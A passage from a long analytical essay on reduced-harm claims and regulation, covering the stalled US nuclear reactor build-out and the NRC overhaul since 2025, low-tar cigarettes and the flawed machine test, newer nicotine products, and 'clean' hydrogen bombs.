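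### Why American orders stopped

Utilities ordered about 250 reactors by the end of 1978 and cancelled almost half of them.

| Years | Reactors ordered in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1966–67 | About 50 |
| 1968–70 | About 35 |
| 1971–73 | About 100 |
| 1974–78 | About 40, all later cancelled |
| 1979–2007 | None |

Many in the industry blame regulation. In July 1971, a federal court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh environmental effects itself. Licensing nearly halted for over a year while the agency rewrote its procedures. Safety requirements multiplied through the 1970s and again after Three Mile Island, and builders often had to tear out and redo finished work.

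The timing of orders fits this account badly. Orders were highest in 1972 and 1973, after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, and had almost ended before Three Mile Island. Demand explains the timing better. Electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year, doubling every decade, and utilities ordered plants assuming this growth would continue. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to less than half that rate, and utilities cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones.

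Regulation more plausibly raised costs. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office compared the costs utilities expected for 75 reactors with the actual costs, in 2006 dollars per kilowatt of capacity, excluding interest.

| Construction began | Reactors | Expected cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $612 | $1,279 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $741 | $2,180 |
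| 1970–71 | 12 | $829 | $2,889 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $1,220 | $3,882 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $1,263 | $4,817 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $1,630 | $4,377 |

Actual costs, before interest, more than tripled in real terms within a decade. A dollar borrowed for five years at 6 percent costs $1.34 to repay, while a dollar borrowed for ten years at 12 percent costs $3.11. Interest rates rose sharply in the late 1970s, just as new requirements were lengthening construction, so each made the other more expensive.

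Researchers still dispute how much of the increase in construction costs came from safety rules. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traces 72 percent of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision. It lists safety regulation as one of several causes, along with falling productivity on building sites. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) reports that South Korea brought costs down over several decades by repeating standard designs. Safety rules therefore do not have to make each reactor more expensive than the last, at least where one builder repeats the same design.

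In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff argued that regulators tightened the rules because the industry was growing. With more reactors planned, each had to be safer to keep the total danger from rising. On this account, the AEC and NRC were informally using standards for individual reactors to limit the total danger, and expansion itself caused part of the cost increase. This is plausible for the early 1970s, when the AEC expected 1,000 reactors by 2000, although no law or regulation set such a limit.

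The readings of regulation as enabling and as constraining nuclear power mostly describe different periods. The liability cap and regulators' acceptance of containment buildings in place of distance from cities made the first boom possible, with help from manufacturers who sold early reactors at a loss. From the mid-1970s, regulation slowed an industry that weak demand was already shrinking. The regime was probably a constraint by then, but abolishing it would not have restored demand.

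### Deaths per unit of electricity

Whether that constraint saved lives depends on which energy sources replaced the reactors that were not built. In *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, Hannah Ritchie estimates that accidents and air pollution cause 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, producing that much electricity would cause about 200 deaths a year with coal and about one every four years with nuclear power.

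The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima but uses a low estimate of the cancers from Chernobyl. One of the higher published estimates is that Chernobyl will eventually cause 60,000 deaths. Spread over the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that reactors have produced, those deaths would raise the rate to about 0.6 per terawatt-hour, still a fortieth of the rate for coal. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution by 2009.

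Total harm from reactors surely rose as the fleet grew from nothing, but total harm from electricity was probably lower than it would have been without them. By the same reasoning, rules that stopped a reactor and led a utility to burn coal instead caused deaths. Many of the cancelled American reactors had no replacement because nobody needed the electricity, so counting 200 deaths a year for every cancellation would greatly exaggerate the toll.

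### The overhaul since 2025

President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), attributes the end of the boom to regulation. It says that 133 of the reactors the government authorized between 1954 and 1978 were completed, that only two authorized since then have entered commercial operation, and that the NRC is "throttling nuclear power development".

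The comparison leaves out the lack of customers after 1974 and the licenses that nobody used. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and by 2025 utilities had completed only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those two cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion.

The order aims to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. It gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on new reactors and directs it to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. It also states that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power". A 2024 law had already told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Congress created the NRC to regulate nuclear power without also promoting it, as the AEC had done, and these changes give the NRC part of the AEC's promotional role.

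The NRC was never likely to fully meet the order's November 2026 deadline for the final rules. By May 2026 it had completed five of 27 planned rulemakings. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected final rules to keep appearing well into 2027.

The most disputed proposal would abolish the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The order calls the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that any dose adds some cancer risk, unscientific and objects that it makes plants protect against radiation below natural levels. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations and to require specific protective steps that become stricter as a worker's dose approaches the limit. The agency had rejected petitions to abandon LNT five years earlier. The newer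 evidence does not obviously favor the change. In 2023 an international study of about 310,000 nuclear workers found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, including at low doses.

Nieh told McDermott that the exposure standards "are not changing". The basic numbers would stay the same, but the proposal would let workers exceed some annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within a longer-term limit. It would also allow case-by-case exceptions to the public limits. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the changes also include higher public dose and effluent thresholds. Existing plants could keep their current programs, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

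The NRC's draft estimate is that the change would save industry about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of the savings went to the country's 94 power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year, which is trivial compared with the cost of Vogtle. On these figures, ALARA was not what kept utilities from building. The estimate does leave out benefits the NRC could not quantify, and Nieh expects the main gain to be clearer requirements for companies designing small reactors.

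LNT also matters for counting total harm. If a million people each receive one millirem, a thousandth of a rem, the model predicts half a death. For ten million people at the same dose, it predicts five deaths, although each person receives one-hundredth of the ordinary public limit. If there is a safe threshold above one millirem, both totals are zero. Radiation protection bodies warn against predicting actual deaths from such tiny doses, but a regulator that abandons the model has no agreed way to add up small exposures across a growing fleet of reactors.

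Other changes are meant to speed up licensing. In October the NRC issued a final rule that lets companies support their applications with results from reactors tested under the Energy or War Department. Applicants must still identify any differences from the tested reactor in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026). A second final rule shortens contested hearings, in which opponents challenge a license. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most should now take about a year, whereas earlier ones often took several. Hearings will start before NRC staff finish their technical review, so opponents may have to begin their case without the final safety findings.

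The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded in September that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because the agency must now submit rule changes to the White House for approval. Nieh rejected this, telling Murphy that the NRC still makes its own regulatory decisions and will take longer than 18 months where safety requires it.

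Quadrupling nuclear capacity with reactors of today's size would take nearly 400 of them. At the working target of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, they would have one core-damage event about every 27 years. The Vogtle design has a calculated rate below one in a million per year, which would make such events very rare if that calculation is right. Small reactors could greatly increase the number of reactors. In April 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a separate licensing route for "high-volume deployment" of microreactors, which are small factory-built plants. Supplying just 30 of the extra 300 gigawatts with ten-megawatt units would take 3,000 of them, and at the same target one core would be damaged about every three years. A microreactor holds far less radioactive material than a large plant, so most of these accidents would be much smaller. Limiting them to one a century would require each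 unit to be about thirty times safer than the target.

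## Reduced-harm claims for filter and low-tar cigarettes

Smoking kills so many people that its risk can be measured by counting deaths, whereas serious reactor accidents are so rare that engineers have to calculate the risk. Yet the figure that reassured American smokers for forty years was a machine measurement of tar, the sticky residue in smoke that carries many of its carcinogens.

A *reduced-harm claim* is a claim that a new version of a dangerous product does less damage than the old one. American officials made one for "clean" hydrogen bombs in the same decade that tobacco companies made theirs for filters. For the claim to be true, the measure behind it must track what users are really exposed to, and people must not use more of the product or stay with it longer. For a smoker,

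lifetime exposure = exposure per cigarette × cigarettes a day × days of smoking

Suppose a new cigarette cuts exposure by 20 percent, but a reassured smoker then smokes 10 percent more each day and quits after 35 years instead of 30. Lifetime exposure would be 0.8 × 1.1 × 35/30, or about 1.03 times what it would have been with the old cigarette. The real result would be worse, because lung cancer risk rises more steeply with years of smoking than with the number of cigarettes a day.

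### The tar derby

In the early 1950s, studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer, and researchers produced tumors in mice by painting cigarette tar on their backs. Cigarette sales per person fell by 2.8 percent in 1953 and 6.1 percent in 1954, according to *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee, 1985). John Calfee was an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising.

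The companies responded with filters. Advertisements for Kent promised "real health protection", although Kent's first filter contained asbestos. Filter cigarettes grew from 1.4 percent of the market in 1952 to about 35 percent by 1957.

Many of the filters did very little. In March 1957 *Consumer Reports* published tests showing that Kent, whose maker had quietly loosened the filter, gave more tar and nicotine than the same company's unfiltered Old Gold. Kent's maker improved the filter, and that summer *Reader's Digest* praised the result. According to an industry history quoted in *Marketing Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (Pollay and Dewhirst, 2001), this praise took Kent from 300 million to 3 billion cigarettes a month within 90 days. Rivals rushed to advertise lower tar and nicotine numbers, in a contest the trade called the "tar derby". By one estimate that Calfee cites,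 the average nicotine yield fell from 3.01 milligrams in 1955 to 1.82 in 1959, and tar fell roughly in proportion.

The FTC ended the contest in early 1960 by persuading the manufacturers to stop advertising tar and nicotine figures. It objected that smokers would read a low number as a health claim, and nobody had shown that less tar meant less disease. Tar levels then fell more slowly.

Public health bodies wanted manufacturers to state tar and nicotine yields again. The American Cancer Society asked the FTC to reverse its policy against stating them, and in 1966 the US Public Health Service said that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine would probably do less harm. In March of that year the FTC told manufacturers they could state yields if they used a standard machine test and made no health claim. It began publishing its own test results in 1967, and in 1970 the companies agreed to print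 the figures in their advertisements. From 1968 the federal National Cancer Institute ran a program to develop a "less hazardous" cigarette, with tobacco company scientists among its advisers.

The health bodies had good reasons to favor low-tar cigarettes. Heavier smokers got more lung cancer, so a smaller dose should have reduced the risk, and millions of people could not or would not quit. But the health bodies wrongly assumed that a cigarette that produced less tar in machine tests would also deliver less to a smoker.

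### Why the machine test failed

The smoking machine took a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a fixed length. Tobacco company researchers had chosen these settings arbitrarily in 1936 to compare the cigarettes of the day, which were much alike. According to the FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2008), the test was meant to compare brands, not to copy human smoking. Those comparisons would have held for smokers if every brand's tar yield had changed by about the same amount when a person smoked it instead of the machine.

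People smoke largely for nicotine, and they adjust how they smoke to get their usual amount, which researchers call *compensation*. It resembles the risk compensation of drivers in safer cars, but it results from addiction and can happen even if smokers don't feel safer. Because smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, smokers who get their usual amount of nicotine also get about their usual amount of tar.

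The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), usually called Monograph 13, explains how cigarette design made it easy for smokers to inhale more tar than testing machines measured. The most important feature was a ring of tiny holes in the paper around the filter. The testing machine left the holes uncovered, so air diluted the smoke in each puff, but smokers often covered the holes with their lips and fingers.

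If half of each 35-milliliter machine puff is air, the machine draws 17.5 milliliters of smoke. A smoker who covers the filter's ventilation holes and takes a 50-milliliter puff gets nearly three times as much smoke. In experiments Calfee cites, blocking the holes raised tar and nicotine yields by 59 to 293 percent.

Manufacturers could also lower the tar reading by making a cigarette burn faster, because the machine puffed only once a minute, while a smoker could puff more often. In twelve leading Canadian brands, the number of machine puffs per cigarette fell from 9.8 to 8.8 between 1969 and 1974, while measured tar fell from 22 milligrams to 19. Longer paper around the filter also lowered the reading, because the machine stopped before reaching the paper and left tobacco unburned that a person could still smoke.

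Low machine readings did not require taking nicotine out of the tobacco. American cigarettes contained about 10 milligrams of nicotine on average, and the brands with the lowest nicotine reading, 0.1 milligram, contained 8.7 to 11.2 milligrams. Average measured tar fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997, but the National Cancer Institute does not consider these measurements a guide to what smokers inhaled.

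Researchers disagree about how complete the compensation was. Monograph 13 concluded that it appeared complete for people who chose to switch brands, because surveys found little or no relation between a brand's rating and the nicotine in its smokers' bodies. Cunningham, Sommarström and colleagues (2014), who worked for British American Tobacco, write in *Longitudinal study of long-term smoking behaviour by biomarker-supported determination of exposure* that the few long-term studies of switching show only partial compensation. Independent evidence also points to a limit. *The Effects of Immediate vs Gradual Reduction in Nicotine Content of Cigarettes* describes an experiment in which smokers' exposure hardly changed between cigarettes rated at 0.9 and 0.4 milligrams of nicotine but fell significantly at 0.1, probably because those filters had too many holes for smokers to compensate fully.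 Very few people smoked cigarettes that weak. For ordinary "light" brands, usually rated at 6 to 15 milligrams of tar, most of the advertised difference was an artifact of the test.

### What the companies knew

Manufacturers understood much of this decades before their customers. In 1961 the research director of Philip Morris warned that smokers who switched to high-filtration cigarettes often smoked more of them to get the same delivery. In 1975 the company tested Marlboro and Marlboro Lights on real smokers and found that both delivered the same amounts of tar and nicotine.

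Pollay and Dewhirst, in *The dark side of marketing seemingly “Light” cigarettes*, reviewed about 150 internal documents, most of them made public through lawsuits. A 1966 Philip Morris report on the market for a "health cigarette" advised that "the illusion of filtration is as important as the fact of filtration". Researchers working for Brown & Williamson told the company in 1967 that the typical smoker felt guilty, anxious and unable to stop, and that advertising might relieve the anxiety.

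The companies also worried about reducing smokers' nicotine intake too much. In 1969 an R. J. Reynolds scientist feared that cigarettes with much less nicotine might wean smokers off the habit, which could mean the "long term liquidation of the cigarette industry". In 1981 British American Tobacco advised against designing cigarettes that prevented smokers from compensating.

Pollay and Dewhirst chose documents for their relevance to low-yield marketing, so their sample cannot show how typical such views were, but several competing firms wrote much the same thing. The reduced-harm claims are also the clearest case of deception among the regimes examined so far, since accurate figures would probably have changed many smokers' minds. Public health officials who recommended low tar in the 1960s did so in good faith, relying on a measurement that manufacturers were learning to defeat.

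### Whether low-tar cigarettes caused less disease

Monograph 13 concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no demonstrated benefit to public health. It had to explain away many studies from the late 1960s onward that had found less lung cancer among people who smoked filter or low-tar cigarettes.

Some of those findings were weak. *Changes in patterns of cigarette smoking and lung cancer risk* (Benhamou, Benhamou and colleagues, 1989) compared 1,057 French men who had lung cancer with 1,503 who did not. The lower risk among those who had switched to filters was not statistically significant. But the pattern appeared in too many populations to be chance.

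The strongest evidence against these claims came from two American Cancer Society studies, which followed large groups of people from 1959 and from 1982. Smokers in the second group used cigarettes with far lower tar ratings but had a higher risk of lung cancer than smokers in the first, even after adjustment for cigarettes per day and years of smoking. Changes in how many people smoked were enough to explain the national trend in lung cancer deaths, without any benefit from filter or low-tar cigarettes.

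The National Cancer Institute offered two explanations for the conflict. People who chose low-tar brands worried more about their health and may have been more likely to quit during a study, which would make their cigarettes look safer. Many studies also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day. If switching to a low-tar brand led someone to smoke 25 a day instead of 20, these studies compared that person with other 25-a-day smokers and did not account for the extra five. Filter cigarettes also contained less tobacco than unfiltered ones, so any real advantage may have come from burning less of it.

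Whether these cigarettes reduced harm remains somewhat uncertain. *Cellular effects of smoke from "safer" cigarettes*, a skeptical British paper from 1984, acknowledged that lung cancer deaths had fallen among younger men, though not overall, after the country moved to filters. Monograph 13 also noted that young British smokers might fare differently from earlier generations. It put the burden of proof on anyone claiming a benefit, since a false claim could discourage people from quitting. That is sensible policy, but a finding of "no demonstrated benefit" under that standard does not prove that there was none. Later evidence has mostly made the cigarettes look worse. In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that design changes since the 1950s had increased smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, now the most common type of lung cancer.

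### Whether "lights" kept people smoking

A useless filter does extra harm only if it changes smokers' behavior. *Brand switching and toxic chemicals in cigarette smoke* reports a national telephone survey of 1,151 smokers, in which 43 percent said they had switched brand or style at some point to reduce the risk to their health. It is much harder to find out whether they would otherwise have quit.

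The most widely reported study, led by Hilary Tindle of the University of Pittsburgh, used a national survey of more than 30,000 current and former smokers. The Pitt Chronicle's *Switching to Low-tar Cigarettes Halves Chance Of Quitting Smoking, Pitt Study Finds* reports that the odds of having quit were 46 percent lower among people who had switched to a lighter cigarette. If 20 in 100 of those who kept their brand had quit, about 12 in 100 of those who switched would have.

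The survey relied on people's accounts of their past, so it cannot establish that switching came first and caused the failure to quit. Roan (2009) pointed out in *Light cigarettes may not help smokers quit* that people who switched might be the ones who found quitting hardest. Someone who quit easily at 25 also had fewer years to try a lighter brand.

Selection can also work in the other direction. In a New Zealand survey, *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound*, smokers of "lights" smoked less, more often planned to quit and were more confident that they could. These differences would lead us to expect more quit attempts, but smokers of "lights" were not significantly more likely to have tried. This is consistent with the idea that light cigarettes let people who are considering quitting put it off. But Hyland and colleagues (2003) followed American smokers over time, which is a better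 way to test this than a single survey, and found that switching to lower-tar cigarettes neither raised nor lowered the likelihood of quitting later. The company documents leave little doubt that manufacturers wanted to keep worried smokers as customers, but the evidence that "lights" had this effect is mixed.

### The record of sales

Figures for the whole country give a rough check on the causal claim.

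| Year | Filter share of sales | Share with 15 mg of tar or less | Cigarettes per adult per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | About 1% | No official figures | 3,550 |
| 1960 | About 50% | No official figures | 4,170 |
| 1970 | 80% | 4% | 3,990 |
| 1980 | 92% | 45% | 3,850 |
| 1990 | 95% | 61% | 2,830 |

Cigarette consumption rose by 17 percent in the 1950s as filters took over, and the slump of 1953–54 ended just as the major companies were all introducing filter brands. By contrast, consumption slipped in the 1970s as low-tar cigarettes went from 4 to 45 percent of the market, and it fell by more than a quarter in the 1980s as they continued to gain share. If low-tar cigarettes had an enabling effect, they slowed a decline in smoking rather than producing growth.

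Calfee explains even the 1950s differently. He argues that health advertising frightened smokers because each promise of protection reminded them of cancer. Smaller companies ran most of these advertisements, since they could win customers from rivals while bearing little of the damage to the industry as a whole. In late 1954 the FTC moved to stop health claims that companies could not substantiate. Advertisements went back to praising taste and sales recovered, so in Calfee's view the regulator had helped the industry.

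His argument about fear is persuasive, because an advertisement headed "Takes the Fear Out of Smoking" mostly reminds people of the fear. His praise for the tar derby now looks weaker, because he treated cigarettes with lower machine readings as better ones. He knew about compensation but thought it mattered less for the filters of the 1950s. The two explanations are compatible, since a frightened smoker who saw only pleasant advertisements for a filter brand had both a reason to switch and fewer reminders of why quitting would be better.

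Filters therefore probably helped the industry recover in the 1950s, and "light" cigarettes probably delayed some people's quitting after 1970, though nobody has a good estimate of how many. Even a small effect would matter, because smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year. If reassurance from low-tar claims accounted for one in a hundred of those deaths, that would be about 4,800 deaths a year, twelve times the number on board airliners worldwide in 2025.

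These claims mainly displaced quitting rather than a ban on cigarettes, which no legislature was close to passing. In 1966, officials could have told smokers that nobody knew whether low-tar cigarettes were safer. The FTC had taken roughly that position until then.

### What reduced smoking

About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, 33 percent in 1980 and 11 percent in 2023. The decline began long before any manufacturer removed the word "light" from its cigarette packets.

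Smoking first declined in response to publicity about its dangers. Consumption per adult peaked in 1963, the year before the Surgeon General's first report on smoking, and per capita sales fell by 6.8 percent over 1968 and 1969, when television stations were broadcasting anti-smoking messages. Higher prices also reduced sales. Studies that Calfee cites imply a drop of about 5 percent for a 10 percent price increase, and sales per person fell by 7.6 percent when Congress doubled the federal tax in 1983. States later raised their own taxes, and a 1998 legal settlement between the states and the cigarette companies pushed prices up further. Smoke-free laws, which spread from the 1970s, protected other people from smoke and gave smokers fewer opportunities to smoke.

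Taxes and smoke-free laws reduce the number of cigarettes people smoke, although neither sets an aggregate limit. The machine test was not designed to reduce consumption. Taxes and smoke-free laws also do not depend on an estimate of which cigarette is safer. A tax applies to every packet, so a smoker cannot avoid it by switching to a "light" brand.

Courts and regulators were very late to act on the claims themselves. In August 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that Philip Morris and other companies had violated racketeering law through decades of fraud, which included selling "light" cigarettes as less harmful when they knew otherwise. Smoking had already fallen to about 21 percent of adults by then, so the judgment cannot have started the decline. Kessler banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", but an appeal delayed the order. Congress banned the words in 2009, effective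 2010. Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, and smokers could still find them easily. The corrective statements that Kessler ordered did not begin to appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017.

The FTC withdrew its guidance on the machine test in November 2008, seven years after Monograph 13. It had asked the National Cancer Institute to examine the test as early as 1994. Of the 36 comments on the proposal, 27 supported withdrawal and seven opposed it. The opponents included all four major manufacturers, which argued that smokers would be confused without a uniform test. One also argued that a new tar derby might follow. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* described the decision as removing the agency's "apparent imprimatur" from cigarette advertising. Although the FTC had never called low-tar cigarettes safer, its name next to the test results made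 them look official.

Similar beliefs can form without an official test. *Slim cigarette smoking in Urban China* found that many smokers there consider slim cigarettes less harmful, although no research has shown that people who smoke them take in less of the harmful chemicals.

### Snus, pouches and e-cigarettes

Low-tar cigarettes failed to reduce harm, but reduced-harm claims about other nicotine products could still be true. Most of the damage from smoking comes from burning tobacco, and several products now deliver nicotine without burning anything. *Snus* is moist tobacco in a small bag that the user holds under the lip. Nicotine pouches work the same way but contain no tobacco leaf, and e-cigarettes heat a liquid into a vapor.

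Snus, a form of smokeless tobacco, has been popular among Swedish men for decades. Only about one adult in twenty in Sweden smokes daily, and men there have unusually low rates of lung cancer. Rodu and Phillips (2008), in *Switching to smokeless tobacco as a smoking cessation method*, looked for a similar effect of smokeless tobacco in an American survey from 2000. An estimated 359,000 men had switched to it in their latest attempt to quit smoking, and 73 percent of them were no longer smoking, compared with 35 percent of men who had used a nicotine patch. However, the men chose their own method, so the comparison has the same weakness as Tindle's, except that here it favors smokeless tobacco.

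Nobody ran randomized trials to find out whether "lights" affected quitting, but such trials exist for e-cigarettes. Hajek and colleagues (2019) assigned 886 people at British stop-smoking clinics to e-cigarettes or to nicotine products such as patches and gum. After a year, 18 percent of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, against 10 percent of the others. Among those who had stopped, however, 80 percent of the e-cigarette group were still getting nicotine from vaping, while only 9 percent of the others still used their assigned products.

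American law now requires evidence on both of the conditions that low-tar cigarettes failed to meet. Under the 2009 Act, a company that wants to advertise a product as less harmful must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product significantly reduces harm "as it is actually used by consumers". The company must also show that the product benefits the population as a whole, including people who do not use tobacco and might start. In 2019 the FDA allowed eight snus products to be marketed with the claim that using them instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of several diseases, including lung cancer.

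A company needs a separate authorization just to sell a new product. In January 2025 the FDA gave one to 20 versions of Zyn, the leading nicotine pouch, finding that they contained far less of the harmful substances than cigarettes and that many adult smokers in the company's study had switched completely. In July it authorized Juul's e-cigarettes, three years after ordering them off the market, and in December it authorized six on! Plus pouches. None of these decisions allowed the makers to advertise lower risk. Zyn's maker had applied for permission to make a claim much like the one for snus, and an FDA advisory committee considered the application in January 2026.

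Newer reduced-harm claims, such as those for nicotine pouches, are easier to test than the claims for filter and low-tar cigarettes. Researchers can measure carbon monoxide in a user's breath and traces of carcinogens in urine, which show what the person took in regardless of how they puffed. Someone who switches completely from cigarettes to pouches inhales no smoke, so they can't increase their exposure by covering a filter's ventilation holes. Someone who uses pouches at work but smokes at home may benefit very little, and the same tests can detect that.

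Long-term disease is harder to test because modern pouches and e-cigarettes are too new for anyone to have used them for forty years, and manufacturers change them often. A trial among smokers cannot show how many teenagers will start using them. In 2024 about 1.6 million American middle and high school students used e-cigarettes, down from more than 5 million in 2019. Many of these students would never have smoked, so the relevant comparison for them is with using no nicotine. The FDA can require companies to track such effects and can withdraw its authorization, but it has never authorized most of the e-cigarettes sold in the United States, so their makers have not shown the agency what users inhale or who takes them up.

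## “Clean” hydrogen bombs and underground testing after the 1963 treaty

In the 1950s people in many countries protested against hydrogen bomb tests, mostly because of fallout, the radioactive material that falls after an explosion. American officials first promised "clean" bombs that would produce little of it. Then, in 1963, they agreed with the Soviet Union and Britain to test only underground. Each measure was supposed to remove the harm that people objected to, and the arms race, a larger danger, could continue once the objection faded. Moving the tests underground did remove nearly all the fallout, but the clean bomb, like the low-tar cigarette, did much less than its promoters claimed.

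### What made a bomb dirty

Nuclear weapons release energy in two ways. *Fission* splits heavy atoms such as uranium, and most of the fragments are radioactive. *Fusion* joins light atoms, such as forms of hydrogen, and leaves no such fragments. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to start fusion, and in most designs further fission supplies much of the energy. The amount of fallout therefore depends mainly on the fission yield:

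fission yield = total yield × share of the energy that comes from fission

Fallout also depends on the height of the explosion. An explosion near the ground sucks up soil or coral, which falls within hours as dangerous dust. After a high explosion, finer particles spread around the world and lose much of their radioactivity before they land.

The United States learned how bad fallout could be on March 1, 1954, when it exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini in the Pacific. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, reports that the testers expected 8 megatons (the force of 8 million tons of TNT) and got 15. The fallout reached more than 230 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died that September. A military analysis found dangerous contamination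 over about 5,000 square miles.

The Atomic Energy Commission denied that its weapons tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised questions about strontium-90, a fission product that gets into food and settles in bones. In 2001 two federal health agencies tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

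### From the Redwing tests to the White House

The AEC tested bombs with less fission in the summer of 1956, during a series of 17 Pacific tests called Redwing. On July 19 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, announced that the series had produced results important from a "humanitarian aspect" as well as a military one. The physicist Ralph Lapp replied that it was part of the madness of the time for grown men to call a hydrogen bomb humanitarian. Within two days of Strauss's announcement, the AEC exploded Tewa, one of the dirtiest bombs of the series.

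| Test | Total yield (megatons) | Share from fission | Fission yield, in Hiroshima bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo, 1954 | 15 | About two-thirds | About 670 |
| Zuni, 1956 | 3.5 | 15% | 35 |
| Navajo, 1956 | 4.5 | 5% | 15 |
| Tewa, 1956 | 5 | 87% | 290 |

Navajo, the cleanest bomb of the series, was a real technical achievement, with a fission yield about a fortieth of Bravo's. But its total yield was so large that the 5 percent from fission still released as much energy as fifteen Hiroshima bombs.

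Testing was an issue in the 1956 presidential election because Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate, wanted to stop exploding hydrogen bombs. Two weeks before the vote, the White House released *Memorandum for the President*, a statement by Strauss (1956) that divided the question of testing into "disarmament" and "fears of radioactive fallout". The division was convenient for the AEC because, if fallout was a separate problem, engineers could solve it without any limit on weapons.

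The scientists took this argument to President Dwight Eisenhower on June 24, 1957. Time's *The Clean Bomb* reports that Strauss brought in Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Mark Mills, all from the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, for a 45-minute meeting. They told Eisenhower that further tests could lead to weapons with almost no fallout, and that a test ban would prevent this. *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the source notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, record that Teller and Lawrence then told reporters about weapons that were 96 percent "pure", and that two days later Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, with "no fallout to injure any civilian or any innocent bystanders".

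On this argument, anyone worried about fallout should want more tests, but it did not persuade everyone in the government. After hearing the scientists' case, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote to Eisenhower urging him not to reverse his position on a test ban. At a briefing that July, recorded in *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957), aides reminded the President that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had called it stupid to talk about "a clean weapon that does a dirty job".

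In August 1957 Eisenhower approved the next Pacific series, Hardtack, according to the *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1957). He would probably have done so anyway, because the armed services wanted new missile warheads. In August 1958, fourteen months after the meeting with Teller and Lawrence, he offered to suspend all testing. When Strauss protested, Eisenhower answered that the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". The clean bomb may have delayed the suspension by some months, but Eisenhower still saw the arms race as the larger danger.

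### What the clean-bomb claim left out

A 10-megaton bomb that was 96 percent clean would still have had a fission yield of 400 kilotons, about 27 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Reducing the fission also did not stop fusion from releasing neutrons, which make the surrounding soil, water and air radioactive (*induced radioactivity*). *Brotherhood of the Bomb* quotes a Livermore designer as saying that they would "activate everything in sight". Absorbing the neutrons inside the bomb would not have solved the problem, because it would have created radioactive carbon.

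Neutrons also turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which has a half-life of about 5,700 years. In 1958 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, estimated that the carbon-14 from each megaton of a clean bomb would kill about 6,600 people over some 8,000 years. The added risk to any one person would be tiny, and the estimated total depends on the linear no-threshold model and a guess about the size of the future population.

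Weight was the main practical obstacle to clean bombs. Herbert York, Livermore's director, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard hydrogen bomb. Navajo weighed more than eight tons, far too much for the missiles then being planned. Norris Bradbury, director of Los Alamos, warned that a cleaner bomb would also be less powerful, but Strauss ignored him. Meanwhile, Livermore was developing a small warhead for submarine missiles that was expected to produce far more explosive power for its weight, but also "dramatically increased fallout".

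Clean weapons entered the American arsenal on a small scale. Histories of the stockpile list reduced-fission versions of two large aircraft bombs, the Mark 36 and the Mark 41, alongside ordinary versions. But the compact missile warheads that later dominated the arsenal got much of their explosive power from fission. The government planned to explode a clean bomb in front of foreign observers in 1958, then cancelled the demonstration.

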